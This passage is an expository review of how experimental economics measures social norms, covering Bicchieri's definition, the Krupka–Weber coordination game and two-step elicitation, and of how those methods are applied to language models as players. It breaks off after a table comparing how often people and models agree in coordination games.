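# Measuring what language-model agents expect of others, and think others expect of them, with the methods of experimental economics

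## What a social norm is made of

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and societies, such as waiting one's turn in a queue, returning a favour or leaving a tip. People who break a norm risk gossip or reproach, but people often follow norms even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off and nobody is watching. Economists study norms because they may explain behaviour that material self-interest does not. Over the past two decades, experimenters have developed ways to measure norms, chiefly by paying people to guess how others judge an action, or by changing what people believe about others and observing what they then choose.

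Researchers now give the same tasks to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's answers might show that it has the kind of expectations about others that sustain norms among people, or only that it has absorbed a lot of information about human customs. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a definition of a norm precise enough to test, and much of the experimental work draws on one by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri.

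### Bicchieri's definition

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, defines social norms for "mixed-motive" situations, in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this kind.
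2. They prefer to follow the rule in such situations, provided that (a) they believe enough others follow it, and (b) they believe enough others expect them to follow it. Some people need more than this under (b): they must also believe that those others want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation, a belief about what others do. Belief (b) is a normative expectation, a belief about what others think one ought to do. The preference in condition 2 is a conditional preference, because it disappears when those expectations do.

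Knowing a rule includes knowing when it doesn't apply. A norm of returning favours, for example, does not cover a favour that was a bribe. People can also know a rule well and arrange their lives so that it never applies. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. The definition allows for this, because a norm exists when enough people have the conditional preference, but a population follows it only when enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. How many people are "enough" varies by norm and by person, so there is no single threshold to find in an experiment.

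The word "expect" in (b) is ambiguous, since I may expect you to do something merely because you always have. *Diagnosing Norms* (Bicchieri, 2016) adopts the stronger reading, that others believe one *ought* to conform. This "ought" is more than friendly advice, as when friends think an overweight man ought to diet but will not punish him for ordering dessert.

"Preference" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, namely a disposition to choose something, all things considered. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it therefore prefers vanilla. Likewise, a parent can dislike hitting a disobedient child but have a conditional preference for doing so, because the neighbours hit theirs and would look down on a parent who did not.

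The "others" in both beliefs are the people whose conduct and approval matter to the person choosing. Bicchieri calls them the reference network, though "reference group" is the more common term. They may live far away, and the person may be wrong about them. Bicchieri's example is the gangsters in the television series *The Sopranos*, who model themselves on what they think are Italian customs and discover that modern Italians gave them up long ago.

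A small calculation shows what the conditional preference does. In the prisoner's dilemma that Bicchieri uses, two players who both cooperate get 3 each and two who both defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. On these payoffs alone defecting is better whatever the other player does. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate her formula for a person who is sensitive to a norm:

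utility = own material payoff − *k* × (largest loss that a breach of the norm causes another player)

Here *k* is zero for someone indifferent to the norm and grows with sensitivity to it. Suppose the norm is to cooperate with those who cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3, so defecting is now worth 4 − 3*k* to the defector, while cooperating is still worth 3. Anyone whose *k* exceeds one third therefore does better by cooperating with a cooperator. Against a defector, defecting is still better for any value of *k*. A player with *k* above one third thus wants to match the other's move. Between two such players, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what they expect the other to do.

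### Habits, fashions, conventions and moral rules

A lot of regular behaviour looks like norm-following to an observer. Bicchieri sorts it by asking which beliefs a person could lose and still behave the same way.

| Kind of behaviour | Example | If people came to believe that others had stopped | If people came to believe that nobody thinks they ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | Using an umbrella in the rain | They carry on | They carry on |
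| Descriptive norm | Wearing high heels because they are in fashion | They stop | They carry on |
| Convention | Driving on the right | They switch sides | They carry on |
| Social norm | Taking only a fair share | They stop | They stop |
| Moral rule | Not killing | They carry on | They carry on |

Habits and moral rules share a pattern because both are unconditional, meaning that people follow them regardless of what they expect of others or think others expect of them. People use umbrellas to stay dry, and only a change in their beliefs about rain or umbrellas would affect that choice. Similarly, when Bicchieri taught at Carnegie Mellon University, some computer students walked through the snow in T-shirts and flip-flops. Everyone else revised their expectations about how students dress but kept their coats on. A person who refuses to kill out of moral conviction finds the reason to obey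 in the rule itself.

Fashions and conventions both depend on empirical expectations, and Bicchieri treats a convention as a special kind of descriptive norm. In a convention, unlike a fashion, the expectations are mutual. A woman who copies a film star's shoes has expectations about the star, but the star has none about her. Drivers have expectations about each other, and each wants to do what the others do. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change went smoothly, presumably because nobody wanted to drive on the left once they expected everyone else to drive on the right. Even this textbook example is not purely a convention, because people blame reckless drivers for endangering others, and *The Rules We Live By* treats such blame as a sign that a convention is turning into a social norm.

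Self-interest works against following a social norm. Knowing that everyone else will take a fair share gives a selfish person no reason to do so, and if anything makes a larger share more tempting. A social norm therefore also needs the normative expectation. People can act on it because they fear punishment or want to please others, but both motives weaken when choices are anonymous. They can also act on it because they accept that others are entitled to expect compliance, and this motive survives anonymity.

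Which of these labels fits a rule depends on the person following it. Fairness may be a social norm for one person and a moral rule for another, and both will divide a cake the same way until they learn that everyone else has been cheating. Even moral rules may be less unconditional than they seem. Bicchieri concedes in a footnote that people in communities where murder is routine can come to find it justified. Observing behavior therefore cannot establish whether a norm is at work, and neither can a correlation between expectations and behavior. People in Philadelphia wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but they would wear them whatever they expected of others. The definition is a claim about what people would do if their expectations were different, so testing it requires changing those expectations.

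Many psychologists and economists use "descriptive norm" for whatever most people do, which would include using umbrellas in the rain, and "injunctive norm" for what a group approves of.

### One's own view and the view one ascribes to others

A personal normative belief is a person's own opinion about what people ought to do. It is easy to confuse with a normative expectation, which is a belief about what others think people ought to do. Asking respondents only whether they approve of something measures their personal normative beliefs. The two can differ across a whole society, as in what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately reject a rule, believe that others support it, and continue to obey it.

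*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) documents a case in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for guessing accurately how the others in the room had answered, and about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national online survey of young men, 82 percent agreed, and 92 percent underestimated that share.

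The researchers told half the men in the Riyadh experiment the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. The correction raised the share choosing the app from 23 to 32 percent. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of men who had heard the true figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, and 6 percent had had an interview, compared with 1 percent. The study was too small to detect a change in employment.

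The figure's effect on sign-ups was just as large among men who had already approved of women working. For these men, the most likely change was in what they believed about their neighbours. The figure may also have persuaded a few other men that it was acceptable for women to work.

A gap between practice and approval is not enough to diagnose pluralistic ignorance. *Diagnosing Norms* cites surveys of women aged 15 to 49 on female genital cutting. In Burkina Faso in 2006, prevalence was 72.5 percent and support for the practice was 11.1 percent; in Chad in 2004, prevalence was 44.9 percent and support was 49.4 percent. The women in Burkina Faso who disliked the practice may each have thought they were alone. They may just as well have known one another's views and had no choice, or found the practice so ordinary that they never considered an alternative. The surveys asked about attitudes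 but not expectations, so their results could not show which explanation was correct.

Theorists also disagree about cases like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes both Bicchieri's account and one by Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, on which a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group hold the corresponding attitude and a significant proportion know this. If almost everyone privately rejects a rule, then on Brennan and colleagues' account there is no norm, only a widespread mistake. On Bicchieri's account, the rule is still a norm, provided people's preferences depend on the mistake, and that seems the more useful verdict for predicting what they will do. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to building norms out of individual attitudes at all.

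Experimenters often use only part of Bicchieri's definition. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, defines a norm as a commonly believed standard of behaviour in a group for a given situation, which leaves out the conditional preference. This simpler definition is sensible when the aim is to find out what a group thinks appropriate, and it suits tasks such as the Krupka–Weber coordination game, which pays players for giving the rating most others give. But a person can know the group's standard and not care about it.

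### Three games

Most of the experiments use one of three games, played for real money and usually between strangers. The sums below are typical.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much of it, *x*, to give to the recipient, who makes no decisions. The dictator ends with 10 − *x* and the recipient with *x*. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing.

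In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers *x* out of $10, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $10 − *x* and the responder gets *x*; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who also cares only about money and expects this will offer the smallest possible sum. Because the responder can punish a low offer by rejecting it, a generous offer may reflect fear of rejection as much as fairness.

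In the public goods game several players, say four, each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, whoever paid in. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, that player earns

20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (total contributions)

Each token contributed returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. In a single round, a player earns more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do. If a player nonetheless contributes more after hearing that the others will contribute, the payoffs cannot explain the increase, and a conditional preference becomes a plausible explanation.

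Small changes to a game's rules can separate motives that the standard version mixes together. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an ultimatum experiment from 2010 in which proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most players believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders knew about it and could see that it had been used. When responders could not tell whether an $8–$2 division came from the coin or from the proposer, $8–$2 became the most common choice. Proposers still knew what others thought fair, but many stopped acting on it when a low offer could be attributed to the coin.

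### Language models as subjects

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It produces sentences by repeatedly choosing one and adding it to the text. Developers first train the network only to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, which produces a base model. Given the start of a questionnaire, a base model continues it in some likely way, which may be an answer or more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of its own output. This produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and is meant to be helpful and safe.

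This second stage complicates any study of norms. A base model's output draws on the writing of all sorts of people, both generous and selfish, but developers have pushed an aligned model towards conduct they approve of. An aligned model that splits $10 equally may therefore be following something closer to the unconditional moral rule in the table than to a social norm.

The prompt is the text that a model receives before it produces its own. In an experiment it normally contains the rules of the game, the player's role, the payoffs and any news about what others have done. A human volunteer brings decades of experience with other people to the laboratory, while a model has only its training and the prompt. The model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless someone stores the record and feeds it back in. A language-model agent is a model inside a program that repeatedly tells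 the model what has happened, takes its output as an action, such as a payment, a message or a command to run, and carries out that action. Several agents can act in the same environment, so an agent may form expectations about other agents as well as about people.

A language-model agent seems able to meet Bicchieri's first condition easily, since its training text is full of rules and complaints about people who break them. It can also state how many people would share $10 and how many would condemn keeping it all. It is harder to tell whether those statements are expectations about the agent's own reference group, because it is unclear whether that group consists of the people who wrote the training text, the user who gives the agent instructions, or the other agents in the game.

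It is unclear which of these beliefs and preferences a language-model agent could have, and a conditional preference is even harder to identify than the beliefs. *The Rules We Live By* treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that appear in the right circumstances and need not be conscious. On that view, an experimenter can look for them in an agent without first deciding whether it has an inner life. But an agent that shares more after the prompt reports that others shared may have a preference that depends on their conduct, or may have taken the report as a hint about the answer the experimenter wanted.

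## Measuring shared judgments of appropriateness with a coordination game

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a task that measures what a group considers appropriate by paying its members for matching each other's judgments. The task addresses two problems with simply asking people for their own opinions. Those opinions can differ from what people expect of one another, as they did in Saudi Arabia, and unpaid respondents have little reason to think hard about their answers. Charness and colleagues call Krupka and Weber's approach the most widely adopted and tested way of measuring norms in experimental economics.

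### The task

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people through the participant pools of three American universities. The task went as follows:

1. Participants practised on an example. Someone finds a wallet in a coffee shop and can take it, ask whether it belongs to anyone nearby, leave it alone or hand it to the manager.
2. They read about a situation in which "Individual A" has to choose, with a list of every possible action. For a $10 dictator game the list had eleven actions, from giving $0 to giving $10, and showed what each player would end up with.
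3. They rated each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate.
4. At the end, the experimenter drew one situation and one action at random and worked out the most common rating for it in that session. Everyone who had given that rating received $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan, on top of $7 for turning up.
5. Krupka and Weber coded the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and averaged them for each action.

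The resulting list of averages is the norm profile. It shows which action is rated best and how much worse every other action is rated. The coding assumes that the four ratings are equally far apart, but nobody asked the raters whether they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people rate three of the actions.

| Action | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Average |
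|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Give $2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Give $5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.8 |

If the experimenter draws "give $2", the five people who called it somewhat inappropriate get the bonus and the other five don't. A rater who thinks $2 is a decent gift, but expects most of the others to call it somewhat inappropriate, does best to call it that too.

### Why the answers should reveal a norm

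Players can earn the bonus even if their ratings have nothing to do with norms. If everyone rates keeping the whole $10 as very appropriate, everyone earns the bonus, and a person who switches to another rating loses it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Agreeing on any of the other three ratings is also an equilibrium. With eleven actions to rate, a group could therefore agree on any of over four million combinations of ratings (4 to the power of 11), all of which pay the same.

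People are often good at such problems anyway. If two strangers can win a prize by naming the same city without conferring, they will probably both name a famous one. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Krupka and Weber expect a shared norm to be the focal point in their task, because the question is about appropriateness and a norm is what people in a group already know about each other's views on that. They left out a neutral rating because the middle of a scale might stand out for reasons unrelated to norms. They also used only four ratings, because people might look for some other way to coordinate if matching were too difficult.

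The task therefore measures a norm only if the group broadly agrees about what is appropriate and raters use that agreement to guess each other's answers.

### From ratings to choices

A norm profile describes judgments, and people may not act on them. To connect the two, Krupka and Weber assume that a person values an action for the money it brings and for how appropriate the group considers it:

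utility = *β* × own payoff in dollars + *γ* × appropriateness rating

Here *β* is the weight on money and *γ* (gamma) the weight on appropriateness. Someone with *γ* = 0 always takes the most money. People in the same position do not all choose alike, so Krupka and Weber use a standard statistical model, the conditional logit, in which actions with higher utility are chosen more often but not always. The share of people choosing an action is

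exp(utility of that action) ÷ sum of exp(utility) over all the actions

In the invented example, the three actions leave the dictator with $10, $8 and $5. With *β* set at 0.5, the shares change with *γ* like this:

| Weight on appropriateness (*γ*) | Give $0 | Give $2 | Give $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| 3 | 8% | 10% | 82% |

Giving $2 never becomes the most common choice. It costs the dictator $2 and is still somewhat inappropriate, so people who care mostly about money do better by keeping everything, and people who care about appropriateness do better by splitting equally.

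The formula resembles Bicchieri's in adding a norm term to material payoff, but it leaves out the conditional preference. An action's appropriateness carries the same weight even when the dictator believes that every other dictator keeps the money. The paper is explicitly about norms of what one ought to do, not customs, but the omission still affects what one can conclude from a good fit between ratings and behaviour.

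### Giving and taking

The main test in the 2013 paper compares two versions of the dictator game with the same possible outcomes. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. A dictator who wants to end up with $8 gives $2 in the standard version and takes $3 in the bully version. Krupka and Weber had 107 people rate the standard version and 92 others rate the bully version.

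| Final amounts (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, standard | Average rating, bully |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters judged taking money more harshly than failing to give it. The difference is statistically clear when the dictator ends up with $6 to $9, but only marginal at $10, where both ratings are near the bottom of the scale.

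Krupka and Weber used these ratings to predict that choices in the bully version would move towards both extremes. More dictators should leave the money evenly divided, because every split that favours the dictator is rated further below the equal split than in the standard version. Those who do take money should be more likely to take all of it, because a small theft is rated almost as badly as a large one. Settling for $8 instead of $10 improves the rating by only 0.23, compared with 0.36 in the standard version.

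They tested this on 106 student dictators who knew nothing about the rating task. After a lecture, each dictator went alone into a hallway, divided real dollar bills between two envelopes and dropped the recipient's envelope into a box. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17 percent of dictators split the money equally in the standard version and 37 percent did in the bully version. Among dictators who left the recipient less than $5, 40 percent left nothing in the standard version and 52 percent left nothing in the bully version. Recipients ended up with an average of $2.46 in the standard version and $3.11 in the bully version.

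Fitting the formula to these choices gave *β* = 0.656 and *γ* = 1.858. One point of appropriateness is therefore worth 1.858 ÷ 0.656, or about $2.83, to the average dictator, and moving from a rating of −1 to a rating of 1 is worth twice that, about $5.66. Small differences in ratings can change a decision. Keeping all $10 instead of splitting equally gains the dictator $5, but it lowers the rating by 1.67 points in the standard version, worth $4.73, and by 1.83 points in the bully version, worth $5.18.

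Krupka and Weber applied the same approach to two experiments that other economists had already run. In one, dictators could leave with the $10 before the game began, and the recipient would never learn that there had been a game. This option had roughly halved the amount dictators shared. Raters gave leaving quietly an average of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping the $10 in the standard game, although the recipient gets nothing either way. In the other experiment, dictators had $5 to divide, and some could also take $1 from the recipient. Adding that option raised the average rating for giving nothing from −0.75 to −0.26, and dictators who had it had been less generous.

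The estimated price of appropriateness was $5.68 in the experiment with the exit and $2.67 in the one with $5 at stake. The weights from Krupka and Weber's own experiment correctly predicted the direction of the changes in both, but predicted too much fairness when the stakes were $5. The price is therefore not a fixed property of people, so comparing it across games with different stakes is risky. All of these experiments also used dictator games, in which nobody has to consider how the other player will respond.

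### Two-step elicitation

Two-step elicitation separates the questions that the coordination game combines. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced it in 2009, in a dictator-game experiment on people's expectations. Participants first said, without payment, whether they thought a dictator should split the money about equally. They then guessed how many others had said yes, and earned a bonus if they were correct. Later researchers have often used the four appropriateness ratings instead of yes or no.

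| What participants report | What they earn money for | Belief measured |
|---|---|---|
| Their own view (two-step, first question) | Nothing | Personal normative belief |
| Their guess about others' own views (two-step, second question) | Matching the answers to the first question | Normative expectation |
| A rating of appropriateness (Krupka–Weber task) | Matching the most common rating in the same task | Expectation of what others will report as the shared judgment |

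An answer in the Krupka–Weber task is strictly a guess about other people's guesses, though it will usually be a normative expectation too. The difference shows up when a whole group is mistaken. If ten people each approve of women working outside the home but believe that the other nine disapprove, all ten will answer "inappropriate" in the Krupka–Weber task and earn the bonus. In the two-step version, they will say in the first step that they approve, guess in the second that the others disapprove, and earn nothing. Both methods detect the expectation of disapproval, which is what matters for Bicchieri's definition, but only the two-step version shows that it is wrong.

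A milder version of this gap appears even in the dictator game. In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß had 438 people in the United Kingdom divide £2.50 and then rate how appropriate it was to give £1 or £1.25, which the study classed as a fair share. About 59 percent personally considered a fair share very appropriate, but only 39 percent expected that to be the most common rating. Most people thought that others cared somewhat less about fairness than they did.

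Plaß also tested whether paying for correct guesses in the second step helps. With a 25p bonus, 41 percent correctly identified "very appropriate" as the most common answer, compared with 28 percent without it. Most of the paid group still guessed wrong, so a normative expectation measured this way can be inaccurate even when it is carefully considered. Asking the questions before the decision instead of after it made no significant difference to how much people shared. But asking about a low share as well as a fair one raised the proportion who expected others to share fairly from 63 to 74 percent, so adding a question about what is appropriate seems to have changed an empirical expectation.

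The weakness of the two-step version is that researchers can't check a personal opinion, so they can't pay respondents for reporting it honestly. If respondents give a respectable answer instead of an honest one in the first step, and others foresee this in the second, both measures will be off. Charness and colleagues cite a test that found only a small and statistically insignificant bias of this kind. They also warn that asking people which single action others consider right can make it look as if there is a norm when people in fact consider all the actions acceptable.

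### Paid and unpaid answers

The bonus in the Krupka–Weber task usually changes answers surprisingly little, given how much the task relies on it. König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, recruited 1,228 Americans online to rate the standard $10 dictator game. Some did the paid coordination task in one of four wordings. Others received no bonus and stated either their own view or what they thought most people's view was. The unpaid answers did not differ significantly from the paid ones.

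This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the sample size. König-Kersting's average ratings only ran from −0.10 to 0.56, while Krupka and Weber's ran from −0.80 to 0.87. He suspects that the range shrank because participants saw the actions one at a time in random order, which made them hard to compare. If people barely distinguish between keeping everything and sharing equally, a difference between methods is hard to detect. König-Kersting also points out that in this game most people's own view is the same as the norm. Asking for either will then give similar answers, which would not be true of a controversial topic.

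In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) used the standard and bully games with 751 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. They compared paid and unpaid versions of the Krupka–Weber task, paid and unpaid guesses about other people's ratings, and a group of "evaluators" who gave only their own ratings. All five methods reproduced the original finding that taking is less appropriate than failing to give, and payment again made no significant difference.

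However, the size of the gap depended on the method. Averaged over the outcomes that favour the dictator, ratings in the bully version were lower by 0.22 points in the paid Krupka–Weber task, by 0.36 among people paid to guess the evaluators' ratings, and by 0.43 among the evaluators themselves. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure how others will answer base their own answers on something simple, such as the final amounts of money, and give less weight to whether the dictator gave or took. If so, the Krupka–Weber task tends to understate differences between norms, which makes the differences it does find more credible.

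The evaluators' ratings also best predicted the choices of Krupka and Weber's student dictators, but by a small margin. They scored 417.8 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, against 419.6 for the paid Krupka–Weber ratings. The evaluators' instructions defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is right, so their ratings were not purely private opinions.

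Payment does matter when people would like the norm to be something else. In the largest test so far, *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026), 2,512 people in the United Kingdom transcribed strings of characters. Each then learned that they had done better or worse than another participant, and rated how appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to whichever of the two had performed better. When participants were not paid for matching the most common rating, those who would lose the bonus under this rule gave it an average rating of 0.63, and those who would gain it gave 0.71. When a match earned £1, both groups averaged 0.67.

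I expect this result to hold up, although Fallucchi and colleagues collected the paid answers in a separate, later round instead of randomly assigning people to paid and unpaid versions. The first of their two unpaid rounds, with 484 people, also showed almost no bias. The evidence for a self-serving bias without payment therefore comes mainly from the second unpaid round, which had 1,020 people.

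### Confusion about the task

Under the original instructions, raters say what they believe is appropriate but are paid for matching everyone else's answers. Many people don't notice the difference. In König-Kersting's first round, only 52 percent could say afterwards whether their task had been to give their own view or most people's, and 44 percent knew what their payment had depended on. Compulsory questions about the instructions raised both figures to 69 percent in a second round. In Huffman and colleagues' study, nearly half of the Krupka–Weber participants failed a similar question at the first attempt, compared with fewer than a tenth of the evaluators.

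The confusion has little effect on the results. König-Kersting found no significant difference between the ratings of people who understood the task and those of people who didn't. Of the 22 average ratings that Huffman and colleagues obtained with the paid task, only three differed significantly from the originals. But in the dictator game, personal opinion and the norm agree, so a confused rater who reports an opinion will usually still give the right answer. The same confusion could seriously distort the results on a topic where opinion and norm differ.

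### Raters with a stake

Most raters are spectators with no stake in the game they judge. Dictators who have just kept the money might prefer to think that keeping it is acceptable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tested this with 114 students in Maastricht. 38 students only read about a €10 dictator game, while the other 76 played it, half as dictators and half as recipients. Everyone then rated the dictator's options and could earn €10 for matching the rating of one randomly chosen person in the same role.

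The three groups gave almost identical ratings. For keeping all the money, spectators averaged −0.81, dictators −0.86 and recipients −0.84, and no comparison between groups was statistically significant for any action. With 38 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small bias. Still, dictators didn't excuse themselves collectively, even though they had a good opportunity to, since they only had to match other dictators.

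Other researchers have found that people do adjust their fairness judgments to suit what they have just done. Erkut and colleagues reply that those experiments asked for personal opinions, which are easier to adjust than guesses about what others will say. The transcription experiment suggests that the bonus also matters, because participants guessed about others in both versions but showed the bias only in the version without the bonus.

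### Coordinating on something other than a norm

Raters might coordinate on what people usually do rather than on what people ought to do. Krupka and Weber use their own data to argue against this. In the standard game, 83 percent of raters called the equal split very appropriate, but only about one dictator in six split equally. If the raters had been reporting what they would do themselves, or what they expected others to do, they would have been badly wrong.

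Raters might also coordinate on an irrelevant feature that stands out. Fallucchi and colleagues tried to induce this in a separate study of 1,105 people. They described a doctor who ignores a beggar, and mentioned that the doctor had read an article calling such behaviour very socially appropriate. Paid raters could have used the article as a cue to help them match, but their average rating was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for unpaid raters. Charness and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers put smiling or frowning faces next to the ratings. The faces made no difference where the norm was clear. They seemed to influence answers where it was unclear, but a second study failed to reproduce that effect.

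A study cited by Krupka and Weber gives more direct support by varying whom raters had to match. Foreign-born students rated behaviour such as tipping and punctuality, and gave different ratings when matching American students than when matching people from their home country, in line with known differences between the countries. They evidently knew more than one set of norms and reported whichever one they were paid to match. This is good evidence that the task measures knowledge of a group's norms, but it also means that a person can do well without belonging to the group or caring what its members think.

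### When raters disagree

An average rating can hide a disagreement. In the standard game, 43 percent of raters called giving away the whole $10 very appropriate and 26 percent called it very inappropriate. The average rating was 0.18, which looks like mild approval. Charness and colleagues note that a split like this could mean that raters are unsure what the norm is, or that the population contains groups with different norms.

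Newer versions of the task are designed to tell these apart. In one, each rater spreads 100 tokens over the four ratings, so someone who is unsure can show it. In another, people draw as many norm profiles as they think exist in the population and guess how many people out of 100 would endorse each. Participants drew four or five profiles on average, even for the dictator game, which some economists have used as their standard example of a situation with one clear norm. Most of the tests that found the Krupka–Weber task robust relied on that game.

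## Running the coordination game with language models as players

A researcher can paste the instructions of the Krupka–Weber task into a prompt and get a language model's ratings within seconds. These may not mean the same thing as people's ratings, because a model has no use for the bonus, may be trying to match the ratings of copies of itself, and can answer the same question a thousand times.

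No published study seems to have run the full task, including the bonus, with models as the players. The closest is *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), in which 1,153 people in the United Kingdom did the paid task, rating the decisions of models that acted as dictators. Other researchers leave out the coordination. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) gives a model many variants of the same prompt and combines its direct judgments into "the social norm used by the LLM". This is closer to a personal normative belief, because nobody asked the model what others would answer. Several experiments from 2026 have models play coordination games, but about cities, colours and names rather than what is appropriate. They are the best available guide to how informative a matched answer from a model is.

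### A bonus the model cannot spend

For a model, the bonus exists only because the prompt states it. It can still change the answer, because the model computes its answer from the prompt. Promising $5 for matching the most common rating makes clear that the task is to match that rating. It also makes the prompt resemble an economics experiment, and the model's training text probably includes reports of many such experiments and their results.

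Researchers have no settled practice on whether to describe a hypothetical payment to the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments on models. Four described a payment, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. Wang and colleagues then compared the two approaches on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two risky assets or between itself and another player, at exchange rates that changed every round. The researchers scored the consistency of these decisions from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all 25.

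In the standard version, the prompt promised to pay out one decision chosen at random. Removing the promise had little effect, and the researchers single out only a drop of 0.004 for GPT-4o in the risky task. Multiplying the returns by 10 lowered Qwen's consistency in the risky task from 0.980 to 0.932, and it fell further to 0.899 at 100 times and 0.802 at 1,000 times. Larger numbers may simply be harder for a small model to handle.

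These decisions don't require predicting anyone else's answer, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a bonus for matching, which defines the task as well as providing an incentive. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the usual payment text so that results remain comparable with human ones. They also argue that models are less likely than people to report untruthfully, which is the problem payment is meant to solve. That claim is doubtful for ratings of appropriateness, because an aligned model's training may make a respectable answer more likely whatever payment is promised in the prompt (a later section calls such a promise an emulated stake).

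Changing what the prompt rewards is a stricter test than removing the reward. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the reward for 12 open-weight models that anyone can download and run on one consumer graphics card. In an altered ultimatum game over 100 points, rejecting an offer gave the responder 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who cares about points should reject anything below 40.

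Only one of the 12 models, R1-Distill, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right place, and it was the only one trained to reason before answering. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have paid 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly where people switch in the ordinary game. It seems to have reproduced this well-known human result instead of comparing the offer with 40. Models like these might give the same appropriateness rating whatever the bonus was for. R1-Distill's success suggests that stronger reasoning models would do better, but one small model is weak evidence.

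### Copies, other models and people

Krupka and Weber's raters had to match other people in the same session. A model could be asked to match people, models from other companies or copies of itself, and matching copies is much the easiest. If a model gives answer *r* with probability *p*ᵣ, two copies agree with probability

sum of *p*ᵣ² over all the possible answers

A model that gives one rating 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time matches its copy 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, and a model that always gives the same rating always matches its copy. Neither model needs any expectation about its copy to match it this often.

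Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much of models' agreement arises in this way. They gave 16 models and 301 Americans 12 open questions, such as naming any city, colour or positive number. Under one set of instructions, subjects just had to pick an answer. Under a second, they were offered a reward for giving the same answer as another subject, and under a third, for giving a different one. People could win $1, while the models were promised only "a reward". Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions.

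| How often two subjects agreed | Just picking | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

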